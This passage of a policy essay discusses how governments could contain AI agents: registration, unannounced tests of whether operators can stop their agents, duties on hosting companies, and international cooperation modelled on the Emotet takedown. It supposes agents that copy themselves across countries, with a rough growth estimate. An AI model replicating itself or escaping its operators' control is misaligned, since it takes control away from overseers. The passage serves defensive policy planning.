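A government can do much of the enforcement against careless operators and known developers without foreign consent. It can require companies within its territory to register their AI agents, renew the registrations and prove in unannounced tests that they can stop the agents. It can require domestic hosts to identify large customers and respond to credible notices, and set security standards for every device on sale. It can also demand incident reports and take a company to court, as California has done.

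Some of these rules would also affect developers abroad, because a foreign developer that wants to sell its model in a large market may accept that market's conditions everywhere. The United States has unusual power to impose such conditions because many leading developers and cloud companies are based there. A small country has less power, since a foreign company might leave rather than comply.

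Once copies are running in several countries, those countries need to cooperate. The operation against Emotet shows that police can do this without a worldwide treaty if the countries hosting the important servers take part. Stopping an agent that has no such servers would require help from many more countries. Governments could prepare by agreeing on contacts who can be reached at any hour, a standard request to preserve data, and the evidence a hosting company needs before it suspends a customer. If each copy made 0.3 new copies a day, 20 copies would grow to about 160 during a week spent finding the right official.
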